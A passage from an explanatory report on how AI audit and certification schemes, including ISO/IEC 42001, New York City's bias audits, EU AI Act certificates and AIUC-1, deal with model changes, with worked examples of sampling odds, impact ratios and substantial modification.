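Monitoring could reveal what the classification missed. The control on operating AI systems covers at least performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support. According to the guidance, monitoring can catch the kind of decline Instacart saw, but the company decides what to measure, how and when. The guidance also recommends an update process that identifies the affected components and informs users.

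Finally, the company must audit its own management system and have its top managers review it. Both must happen at planned intervals, but the standard sets no maximum length for them. Internal auditors must be objective and impartial, though they can be employees.

Put together, the duties to reassess and the duties to report cover different changes.

| Change | What ISO/IEC 42001 requires of the company | Must it tell the certifier? |
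|---|---|---|
| The head of AI risk leaves | Reassign the role to someone competent | Yes |
| The company extends its certified operations to a new use | New risk and impact assessments, if the change is significant | Yes |
| The company replaces its main model | New risk and impact assessments, if the change is significant | Only if the change may affect the management system |
| A supplier replaces the model unannounced | New risk assessment, if the company notices and the change is significant | Only if the change may affect the management system |

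### Controls that name model changes

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance, has written controls that deal with model changes more directly. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) is for auditors of companies that train or fine-tune models. Under these guidelines, the companies should have an independent assessment at least once a year, about as often as ISO/IEC 42001 certificate holders have surveillance audits, and review their audit policies every year or after significant changes.

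A further control calls for independent assessments in response to significant changes or emerging risks. Auditors should check that the company's policies define what triggers such an assessment, and the guidelines give model updates, retraining and shifts in use as examples. A company that followed this control would be much less able to treat a new model as outside its auditor's remit. But the company writes the policy, so it can still set a high threshold for an assessment.

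The guidelines also describe how to find changes that a company has not mentioned. For the control on secure development, the auditor obtains the company's list of every model it developed or modified during the period and checks it against training logs, model repositories and deployment records, which may include models missing from the list. The auditor then chooses a sample and checks that each model in it went through security, privacy and bias testing before release.

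However, the yearly assessment may not provide additional evidence. Auditors can confirm that it took place by looking at existing reports, and the Cloud Security Alliance lists ISO/IEC 42001 reports among the examples. If a vendor meets both sets of requirements, a buyer may be seeing the results of a single audit.

### A new model the day after the audit

Suppose a certified vendor replaces the language model in its CV-ranking tool the day after a surveillance audit. The certificate stays in force. If the vendor's procedures, key staff and scope are unchanged, it probably does not have to report the change, and the next audit may be a year away.

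There is a good argument that the certificate should remain valid when a model changes, because it covers the company's procedure for changing models and is still accurate if the company used that procedure for the change. A certificate that lapsed with every new model would be of little use to a company that rents its models. When Google redirected Gemini 3.7 Flash, the model had been on sale for only eight weeks, barely long enough to arrange another audit. A rule that made every improvement expensive would also encourage companies to keep old models.

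However, nobody outside the company may ever check whether it used the procedure for the model change, because auditors examine only a sample of the available records and next year's sample may not include that change. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires auditors to state in their report that they sampled the records and to warn the client of the resulting uncertainty.

Suppose a company makes 60 model changes in a year, and three of them skip the procedure. An auditor who picks six changes at random has about a 28% chance of finding at least one of the three. A sample of twelve raises the chance to 49%. If half of all the changes had skipped the procedure, a sample of six would include at least one of them about 99% of the time. This kind of audit is therefore likely to detect that a company routinely ignores a procedure, but it can easily miss an occasional lapse, even one that involves the company's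 most important product.

Auditors can choose which records to examine instead of picking them at random. A surveillance audit must include a review of changes, and a competent auditor would want to see the main model's records first. The Cloud Security Alliance's inventory method would help ensure that the change was on the list. Delaying the switch until the day after the audit may not hide it either, because a company rarely chooses and installs a new model overnight. Someone must have proposed the change before Tuesday, and the standard requires a risk assessment when a significant change is proposed. An auditor who asked about forthcoming changes could have read that assessment or discovered that it did not exist.

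These replies answer much of the objection for changes that the company makes itself, but they work less well for changes made by the supplier. If the supplier redirects a model's name to a new model, the company has no proposal, no approval and perhaps no record for an auditor to sample. Even if the company's staff diligently follow a sound procedure, the new model can go untested until monitoring picks up a difference. An auditor should therefore ask companies that rent models how they would find out about a change at the supplier. A company that uses fixed versions, reads its suppliers' changelogs and regularly repeats its own tests has a much better claim to a working procedure than one that relies on the supplier to email it about changes.

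Even a perfect procedure does not show whether the new model ranks candidates fairly, which is probably the recruiter's most important question. The certificate does not show this either, and the audit report is confidential unless the vendor agrees to release it. On request, the certifier will confirm whether the certificate is valid and what it covers. To learn about the new model, the recruiter has to ask the vendor for its latest risk and impact assessments. ISO/IEC 42001 allows the vendor to share its impact assessments where appropriate but does not require it to, so a recruiter who wants to see them after every model change should put that in the contract.

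## Time-limited audits and certificates for a particular system

A recruiter who wants evidence about a CV-ranking tool itself, not just its vendor's procedures, needs an audit or certificate for that particular system. These usually have a time limit, such as one year for New York City's bias audits and up to four or five years for certificates under the EU's AI Act.

A time limit sets the last day on which someone may rely on an audit or certificate. Scheme designers choose the limit in advance, and it is the same for a tool that never changes as for one that its vendor rebuilds every month. A certificate valid until December therefore does not assure anyone that the system in use, then or even today, is the one the auditor examined. Confirming that would require a record of the exact version audited and someone to compare it with the version in use.

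Time limits are still useful because nobody has to judge whether a change is significant, and anyone who knows the date of an audit can tell whether it has lapsed. A repeat audit can also reveal problems in a system that nobody has changed, as happened at Instacart. The drawback is that an outdated result can stay in force until the next examination. If a system changes once, at a random time between two examinations, this lasts for half the interval on average, which is six months under a yearly audit and two years under a four-year certificate if nobody tests the system in between.

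### What a New York City bias audit measures

New York City's Local Law 144 (2021) prohibits employers and employment agencies from screening candidates with an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has audited the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and, at least ten business days before using the tool, notify candidates who live in the city. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

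The employer is responsible for the audit even if it rents the tool. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law does not require the vendor to have its tool audited, but the vendor may hire an independent auditor and share the results with its customers. The city does not approve auditors, but it disqualifies anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

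The auditor calculates a selection rate for each group, which is the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest rate to get that group's impact ratio. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8.

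The auditor must make the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. A worked example in New York City's *The Rules of the City of New York* shows why the combinations matter. These are some of its figures:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
| All women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.979 |
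| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

The tool selects men and women at almost equal rates overall, but it selects Black men only about four fifths as often as White men. The impact ratio for Native American women is slightly lower, at 0.79, but it means little because the group had only 17 applicants. Selecting one more of them would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data if they justify the omission and still publish the group's size and selection rate.

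Some tools score candidates without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can miss a large disparity at the top of the ranking. For example, half of the men and half of the women might score above the median, for an impact ratio of 1, while men take nearly all the places in the top tenth. An employer that interviews only the top tenth would then interview hardly any women, even though its published impact ratio is 1.

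US enforcement agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection confirms that the law requires no particular action after a bad result. Under this law, an employer can use a tool for another year whether the audit finds a ratio of 0.5 or 0.98, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

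### Whether a changed tool needs a new audit

If the vendor replaces the tool's language model three months after the audit, neither the law nor the city's rules expressly require another audit before the year is over.

A rejected candidate could argue that the rules implicitly require a new audit when a tool's model changes. The law requires an audit of the tool in use, and a tool with a new model is arguably a different tool. Employers must also publish the "distribution date" of the audited tool, which suggests that the drafters had a particular release in mind. However, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) defines this as the date the employer began using a specific tool, and a new model need not change that date. The employer can reply that it still uses the same vendor's product to rank the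 same CVs. This reply is plausible because the rules contain no test for when an updated tool becomes a new one, though a cautious employer would commission another audit anyway.

Even the next yearly audit may not accurately describe the new model. The auditor must use historical data, meaning records of the tool's actual use on candidates, and may use specially prepared test data only if there are too few records for a statistically significant result. If the tool counts as the same tool after the change, these records include decisions by both the old and new models.

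In the earlier example, 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advanced. If 50 of the next 100 men and 30 of the next 100 women advance under the new model, the impact ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.6. An auditor who combines all the records will find that 100 of 200 men and 70 of 200 women advanced, and will report a ratio of 0.7, which is wrong for both models. The city lets auditors limit the data to a particular period if the summary explains why, so an auditor who knew about the change could separate the two models' decisions, but the rules do not require this.

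The rules also set no maximum age for the data. The one-year limit runs from the date of the audit, so an audit conducted last week can use data on decisions made several years ago. Gerchick and colleagues compared audit reports from 2023 with their 2024 successors and found that some of the new ones appeared to use data from the same period as the old. An employer can meet the yearly deadline by posting such a report, even though it contains no data from the past year.

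An employer can also rely on an audit of other employers' data if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Gerchick and colleagues found that several employers' audits of tools from the vendor HireVue contained identical results, possibly because they shared an underlying analysis. Employers often set different cut-off scores for the same tool, so a figure based on their combined data may not describe any of them well.

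Test data can be worse. In one audit the researchers examined, a random-number generator produced the applicants' scores. An employer can't learn anything about its tool from an audit like that, even by repeating it the next year.

Facchini found that GPT-4.1's biases shifted between September 2025 and September 2026, which suggests that a one-year limit on an audit's validity can be too long even when the model keeps its name. A shorter limit would help only if each audit also had to use recent data and identify the version examined.

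### How many employers publish and renew their audits

In the first large count, *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for audit reports and candidate notices from 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found that 18 employers (about 5%) had posted an audit and 13 (about 3%) had posted a notice. By September 2024 a crowd-sourced tracker listed 25 companies that had posted audits, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Two of them had later taken their audits down. Gerchick and colleagues searched until early November 2024 and collected 44 reports, containing 116 separate audits, from 31 organisations. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

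These counts cannot show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore rent the same CV-ranking tool and have different duties, because one treats the ranking as decisive and the other gives equal weight to a recruiter's opinion. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the tool. An employer with no published audit may have no covered tool, may have posted its audit somewhere hard to find, or may be ignoring the law. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance".

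Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost far more, and a published audit with a low impact ratio could help someone bring one. Employers with poor results may therefore be less likely to publish, and the published ratios would then make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

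Renewal is the better test of a one-year limit, because an employer that has published one audit has already accepted that the law applies to it. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023, and 13 of them were followed by a report from 2024. The true share of lapsed audits could be well below half, because some employers behind the other 12 may have stopped using their tools, and audits from late 2023 were not yet due for renewal when the search ended.

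Changes in results from year to year are hard to track. Employers have to publish only their most recent audit, and the researchers noticed that many new reports replaced the old ones at the same web address. The reports generally lacked version numbers or other details that would show whether a tool had substantially changed. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date the employer began using the tool, although the law requires that date. If a tool's impact ratio fell from 0.9 to 0.8 between two reports, readers could not tell whether the vendor had changed the tool or different people had applied.

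The figures can be uncertain even on the day of the audit. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and the calculations excluded them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each published impact ratio could be if all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question. In that extreme case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the more realistic assumption that the missing applicants resembled the others, the share was 28%. For some tools, the missing data may matter more than any change since the audit.

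### The Comptroller's review of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

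Researchers had already identified all of these companies as having published an audit. The companies are probably among the more diligent employers, and the sample provides no evidence about employers that had published none. The 17 findings are also only potential violations, which nobody has tested in a hearing.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. Candidates seldom know that a tool has ranked them, let alone when it was last audited, and those who wanted to complain had trouble doing so. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer suspected of breaking the law. They write for DCI Consulting, one of the main firms that carry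 out these bias audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement.

Their most important finding for the one-year limit is that the department did not routinely check whether employers had renewed their audits, or even identify the dates of the audits. The time limit is the only part of the law that an official could enforce without understanding the tool, because it only requires checking a date.

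The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, and it promised to monitor the yearly audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. *Null Compliance* had described the department as lacking the power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows such investigations and that the department rarely conducted them.

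Enforcement may since have become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more money and staff under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission, and advises companies to expect more aggressive action. This advice concerns the department's work in general, so it is only indirect evidence of how it enforces the rules on hiring tools.

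Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, advise employers to require vendors by contract to notify them of changes, which would give employers the warning that New York City's rules do not provide. They also describe a Connecticut law that borrows from New York's but leaves out the yearly audit. From October 2027, Connecticut employers must tell applicants and employees about their tools, and courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they decide discrimination claims. An employer would presumably find it harder to defend itself with a test of a model it no longer used.

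### Four- and five-year certificates under the AI Act

The AI Act sets substantive requirements that a high-risk system must meet, so its certificates attest to more than a New York bias audit does. They can also last much longer. According to the European Commission's *Article 44* page, the Act as adopted in 2024 allows certificates to run for up to five years for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, and up to four years for the uses listed in Annex III, which include biometrics and hiring. A notified body can set a shorter period.

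To renew a certificate, the provider must apply and the notified body must reassess the system. Each extension has the same maximum length. If the notified body approves a change during the term, it may issue a supplement to the certificate, but the supplement expires with the certificate. A provider therefore can't postpone renewal by getting an update approved in the final year.

According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system (its procedures for designing, developing and testing AI) and the technical documentation of the particular system. The body can obtain access to the training and test data, and if the provider's tests are unsatisfactory, the body must carry out adequate tests itself. It can also ask to examine the trained model, including its parameters, but only after other reasonable means have proved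 insufficient.

The resulting certificate must contain the information needed to identify the system, so an inspector could compare it with the system in use. This is a clear advantage over a New York audit summary. Providers must also tell the notified body about changes that could affect compliance or the intended purpose.

After issuing the certificate, the notified body carries out periodic audits, for which the annex sets no frequency. These audits check that the provider still maintains and applies its quality management system, much like surveillance audits under ISO/IEC 42001. The notified body may run additional tests on the certified system during an audit, but it does not have to. A system could therefore go four years without an outside test if the provider kept its paperwork in order and reported no relevant change. A conscientious notified body would probably test more often,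 especially if the system's behaviour was likely to shift.

If the notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets. The response must be proportionate, and the notified body must give reasons for it. Providers can appeal. However, a notified body that examines only the quality management system may not learn of a decline in accuracy unless the provider's monitoring detects it.

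These periodic audit rules do not cover every certified system. AI in most of the products listed in Annex I follows the assessment procedure in the product's own legislation, plus some of Annex VII's rules on testing and on access to data and models. Annex VII's surveillance rules do not apply, so any follow-up audits happen under the product legislation.

### Most listed uses receive no outside certificate

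For most of the uses in Annex III, no outside body examines the system before it goes on sale, so Article 44's four-year limit does not mean that an outside body examines every hiring tool or credit-scoring system at least once every four years. Annex III has eight points, the first of which is biometrics. For points 2 to 8, which include hiring, education and credit scoring, providers use "internal control", one of the two routes described in a guide by the Spanish AI agency, AESIA (2025).

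Under internal control, the provider checks that its own quality management system complies with the Act. It then checks the system's technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that the development process and the plans for monitoring after release match the documentation. No notified body takes part, so there is no certificate to expire and no periodic outside audit. The provider must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the system, but not merely because time has passed.

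Even providers of biometric systems may choose internal control instead of a notified body if they have fully applied the relevant European standards or the Commission's common specifications. If neither exists, or the provider has applied only part of a standard, it must use a notified body. More providers will therefore be able to assess themselves once the missing standards are ready. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body.

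The July 2026 amendment kept hiring tools under internal control. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A certificate for a biometric system issued on 2 December 2027 could remain valid until December 2031.

A company that sells the same CV-ranking tool in New York and Paris will therefore face very different checks. Its New York customers need an outside audit every year, but the auditor only has to calculate ratios, and the customers may keep using the tool whatever the results. In Paris the tool will have to meet requirements such as data quality and accuracy, but the company itself will assess whether it does and will have no fixed deadline for repeating the assessment.

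The case for relying on providers is that they know their systems better than an outsider does, and that there may not be enough notified bodies to assess every tool for hiring, teaching and lending. The Act lets the Commission move any of the uses in points 2 to 8 to outside assessment without new legislation from Parliament and the member states, after considering how well internal control has reduced risks and whether notified bodies have the capacity. But without outside assessments for comparison, the Commission may find it hard to tell how well internal control is working.

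### A private certificate with quarterly tests

AIUC-1 is a private certificate for AI agents, which can take actions such as looking up a customer's account or issuing a refund. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, launched it in 2025. Fin, a vendor of customer-service agents, says in its guide *AIUC-1 Certification* that a certificate lasts 12 months and that its holder must have the agent tested at least every three months to keep the certificate valid.

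CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists controls that require outside testers to check, at least quarterly, whether the agent produces harmful outputs, such as biased, deceptive or dangerous advice, and whether it discusses subjects outside its job. Unlike a review of the company's procedures, these tests could reveal that a new model had started promising customers refunds they were not entitled to.

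Quarterly tests also shorten the wait between a change and the next outside test. If a supplier replaces the agent's model at a random moment, the new model will run for about six weeks on average before an outsider tests it, compared with six months under a yearly audit. The longest wait is about three months. Gemini 3.7 Flash was on sale for less time than that before Google redirected its name to another model, so a company could in principle adopt a model and lose it between two tests.

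The standard also changes every quarter. This helps it keep up with new kinds of attack, but two agents certified nine months apart may have met different requirements. A buyer comparing them should ask which edition each certificate refers to and request the latest quarterly test results.

The buyer should also check which agents the certificate covers. Schellman, an audit firm that assesses companies against AIUC-1, says that a company with several agents typically starts with the riskiest, which are those that act most independently or handle the most sensitive data. This order is sensible, but it can leave a certified company with agents that nobody has assessed.

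The process usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman. AIUC's staff first identify the gaps between the company's practices and the standard, then help the company close them. The rules for ISO/IEC 42001 forbid certifiers from giving their clients this kind of help. AIUC leaves the formal audit to a separate firm, which reduces the conflict of interest, but AIUC presumably still benefits when more of the companies it has helped are certified.

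## When a change makes a new assessment necessary

Under the AI Act, the provider of a hiring tool must repeat its assessment only after a "substantial modification". The same term determines when a notified body must reassess a certified system and when a customer that alters a system takes over the legal duties of the company that built it. The definition is clear at the extremes, but many ordinary updates fall in between.

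### The definition

Under Article 3(23), which the European Commission reproduces in full, a change to an AI system is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

- It happens after the system has gone on sale or into use.
- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, or it alters the intended purpose that the assessment covered.

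Providers can keep some future changes outside the definition by describing them in the initial assessment. Whether any other change falls within it depends largely on what it means to "affect" compliance. The requirements cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. Suppose an update lowers a tool's accuracy from 92% to 90%, and the provider promised at least 88% in its documentation. The provider could argue that the update did not affect compliance because the tool still complies. A regulator could reply that it did, because the tool now meets the accuracy requirement less well.

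The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives the regulator some support. Recitals are the introductory explanations in an EU law. They help courts interpret its articles but cannot override them. This one covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Under that wording, a provider that replaced its model would need a new assessment even if the model later turned out to comply.

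In practice the two wordings may lead to similar amounts of work, because a company that assesses its own product has to run many of the tests in a new assessment just to find out whether it needs one.

### What a new assessment involves

A substantially modified system must undergo a new conformity assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, this applies even if the modified system stays with its current user.

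*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), Daniel Schnurr's paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, traces the rule to the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on EU product law. Under the 2022 edition, a modified product counts as new if the change alters its original performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the initial risk assessment, the change also alters the nature of the hazard or raises the risk, and someone supplies the product or puts it into use. For example, if a factory fits a stronger motor to a press, the press may crush things that the original could not, so the maker's safety assessment no longer covers it.

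The AI Act's definition is broader because it also covers changes that do not make the system more dangerous. Schnurr notes that a substantial modification could even take a system out of the high-risk category.

Under the Blue Guide, a provider doing a new assessment need not repeat tests or write new documentation for aspects that the modification does not affect. If a vendor adds a scanner for paper CVs, it has to check whether scanning errors lower anyone's ranking, but it can keep its existing records of how it trained the ranking model. Reusing earlier work saves much less effort when the vendor replaces the language model, because almost every result on accuracy, bias and robustness came from tests of the old model.

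The Blue Guide also lets companies treat software updates that do not affect compliance as maintenance. It is only guidance, but a similar definition of substantial modification in the EU's Machinery Regulation will be binding from January 2027.

### How a notified body handles a change

Under Annex VII, a provider with a certified system must tell its notified body before making any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. It must also report any such change that it learns has already happened, which would include a supplier's unannounced replacement of a model. The notified body then examines the change and decides whether the change requires a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the existing certificate.

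This arrangement has an advantage over ISO/IEC 42001, under which a company may have no duty to tell its certifier about a new model. The threshold for reporting a change is lower than the threshold for a new assessment, so the notified body decides the close cases rather than the provider. But the provider still decides which changes "could" affect compliance, so the notified body will not normally hear about a change the provider considers harmless.

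The European Commission's copy of the annex sets no deadline for the decision. It also does not specify whether a provider may keep a system running while the notified body examines a change that has already happened. A provider whose supplier has withdrawn the old model may have no assessed version to go back to.

Providers must also report planned changes to their quality management system and to the list of AI systems it covers. The notified body decides whether the altered quality system needs reassessment.

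This procedure applies in full to biometric systems that a notified body has certified. The July 2026 amendment extended part of it, Annex VII's rules on quality systems and periodic audits, to AI in medical devices and most other regulated products (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* prints the old and new wording together). The amendment did not extend the rule on approving changes to the AI system itself, so medical-device law determines whether an outside body must approve a new model in a medical device.

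Providers of hiring tools assess their own products and also decide whether a change is substantial. A national market surveillance authority can enforce the rules against them, but it would first have to find out about the change.

### When the modifier becomes the provider

A customer can also modify a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer, importer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

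- puts its own name or trademark on the system
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The new provider takes over the provider's legal duties, including the conformity assessment. The company that originally supplied the system is no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must cooperate with the new provider. The July 2026 amendment specified that this cooperation includes, where relevant, supplying technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing.

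A supplier can avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception suits the maker of a general chatbot but, on a literal reading, does not help the vendor of a hiring tool, because that tool is high-risk from the start.

Schnurr finds no direct duty on a modifier to tell the original provider what it has changed. A vendor may therefore not know that it is no longer the provider of one customer's copy, or that it owes that customer help. The customer has little reason to tell the vendor, because if it admits that its changes were substantial, it takes on legal duties that an employer is unlikely to have the staff or data to meet.

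### A hiring tool that its users adjust

In Schnurr's main example, a retailer buys a tool for screening job applications. The vendor has assessed the tool for ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs. Schnurr describes one change that is probably substantial and four variants that are harder to classify.

| Change | Who makes it | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| The tool also evaluates employees for promotion, using attendance and performance data, and analyses candidates' videos | Retailer | Likely, if the initial assessment did not cover it |
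| The tool screens applicants for every job at the company | Retailer | Unclear |
| The retailer retrains the model on the past twelve months of applications | Retailer | Unclear |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | Retailer | Unclear |
| The vendor replaces the underlying language model, which significantly affects accuracy | Vendor | Depends on what the initial assessment anticipated |

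The first change would probably require a new assessment on any reading of the Act, because it adds video analysis, uses a new kind of data, and extends the tool to promotion decisions, which the Act lists as a separate use. The retailer would become the provider of the modified tool and would have to carry out the assessment.

When the retailer extends the tool to every vacancy, the code and the training data stay the same. Schnurr sees ambiguity in such an expansion within one listed use. However, the Act's definition of intended purpose includes the "specific context and conditions of use", and the vendor assessed the tool for entry-level shop work. There is a good argument that ranking accountants is a different purpose. That argument would be weaker if the vendor's sales material had described the tool simply as software for screening applicants.

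Retraining on recent data of the same kind may slightly shift the rankings between demographic groups, even though it looks like ordinary maintenance. One such shift may be too small to matter, but the law does not specify how large a shift must be to require a new assessment.

The vendor lets customers change the scoring weights and cut-off, which can alter the results a great deal. Suppose that with a high cut-off, 10% of men and 6% of women reach the shortlist, for an impact ratio of 0.6. With a lower cut-off, 50% of men and 45% of women might reach it, for a ratio of 0.9. Lowering the cut-off would make the retailer's results fairer by this measure, but the retailer could later reverse the change. The vendor must have foreseen that customers would use these settings, but it may have tested only a few combinations. A careful vendor would state in its instructions which range of settings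 it had assessed.

The vendor's new language model fairly clearly affects compliance, because accuracy is one of the Act's requirements and Schnurr assumes that the model significantly affects it. The remaining question is whether the vendor foresaw the change. A vendor could write in its initial assessment that it would update the model from time to time, but it could not have tested a model that did not yet exist. It would be strange if such a general statement exempted every later model from a new assessment, though the definition does not say how specific a plan must be.

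The definition also does not depend on who makes the change. If a supplier redirects a model's name to a newer model, the hiring tool has changed, and its vendor may need a new assessment because of a change it did not choose or notice. Article 25 requires the vendor and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the vendor needs to comply, and since July 2026 it has expressly included suppliers of AI models. A vendor could use that agreement to ask for advance notice of model changes, which the standard contracts that Facchini examined do not guarantee.

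Vendors often test a new version on a small share of real users before releasing it to everyone. Schnurr points out that a regulator could regard such a trial either as research on the new version or as use of a modified system. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. High-risk systems can be tested in those conditions under a separate route, which requires a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. A vendor that sent every twentieth applicant to a new model without telling anyone would meet none of these requirements.

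### A hospital where one update upsets other systems

Schnurr's second example is a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors, each with its own assessment:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications before surgery.
- System B uses that estimate when it suggests doses of anaesthetic.
- System C watches patients on the ward and raises an alarm sooner for those whom System A rated as high-risk.
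- System D uses System C's results to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

The vendor of System A recalibrates it on a newer, larger dataset, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so the update on its own is probably not a substantial modification.

The update can still make System C worse. An 80-year-old whom System A used to rate as high-risk might now be rated, correctly, as medium-risk. System C then applies a looser alarm threshold to that patient. System C's vendor tested the thresholds with the old ratings, when "medium-risk" described a healthier group. The alarm may now come too late, and System D may use the same lower rating to plan an earlier discharge.

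Nobody has clearly broken the rules on modification. The vendor of System A followed its plan, and the vendors of the other systems changed nothing. The hospital connected the systems but did not alter any of them. The Act's definition concerns a change to "an AI system", and it is not obvious how that definition applies when the risk comes from how several systems interact.

Written agreements under Article 25 could help if System A counts as a component that System C uses, but that is uncertain when the hospital's own software passes the data between them. The vendors also have to monitor their systems after release, and the vendor of System C might notice late alarms in its data. But only the hospital knows that all four systems are connected, so it is best placed to request a test of the whole chain whenever a vendor announces an update.

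### An assistant that nobody assessed for hiring

The definition of substantial modification compares a system with its initial conformity assessment. A general-purpose assistant, such as a chatbot a company licenses for all its staff, usually has no such assessment because its provider did not sell it as a high-risk system.

If the company deliberately builds a recruiting tool on top of the assistant, it clearly becomes the system's provider under the Act, because it has changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one. This is true even though the underlying model is the same. Schnurr describes such a tool, which sends a job description and a batch of CVs to the model and gets back a ranked shortlist.

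The answer is much less clear if the company builds nothing and its HR staff start using the assistant themselves. They might begin by asking for summaries of long CVs, then ask for a table comparing the candidates' skills, and eventually accept whatever order the assistant puts the candidates in. Summarising might count as preparatory work, which the Act allows a provider to treat as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. Ranking would not look preparatory. The staff may move from summarising to ranking without anyone deciding to change the assistant's purpose.

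Article 25 is also hard to apply here because the Act defines the intended purpose as the use that the *provider* intends, and has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for use that departs from that purpose. An HR department that ranks candidates with a general assistant might be changing the assistant's purpose or merely misusing it. The employer would become a provider under the first reading, while under the second there might be no provider responsible for assessing the system as a hiring tool.

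Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. His example is university teachers who ask an AI assistant for exam questions and sample answers, then grade the students' work themselves. Treating the university as the provider of a high-risk system seems excessive, and the teachers would probably stop using the assistant or stop mentioning it. With a high threshold, however, an employer could use an assistant as a hiring tool without anyone assessing it for bias.

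Agents make the boundary even harder to place. If a company gives an agent access to its email and files and tells it to fill a vacancy by June, the agent might rank the applicants on its own, even though nobody chose to use it for screening. Schnurr concludes that Article 25, which assumes that someone modifies the purpose, fits such systems badly and that the Commission should provide guidance on who is responsible.

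### Small changes that add up

A provider that compares each update only with the version before it can miss a large change made in small steps. For example, a vendor might promise to reassess its hiring tool whenever an update lowers the impact ratio for women by 0.03 or more. If the ratio starts at 0.86 and each of eight updates lowers it by 0.01, it falls to 0.78 without triggering a reassessment.

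| Update | Impact ratio | Fall from previous version | Fall from last assessed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | | |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.03: reassess |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.03: reassess |
| 7 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

If the vendor compares each version with the previous one, it never reassesses the tool, even though the ratio falls below the four-fifths threshold that US agencies use. If it compares each version with the last version it assessed, it has to reassess the tool after the third and sixth updates.

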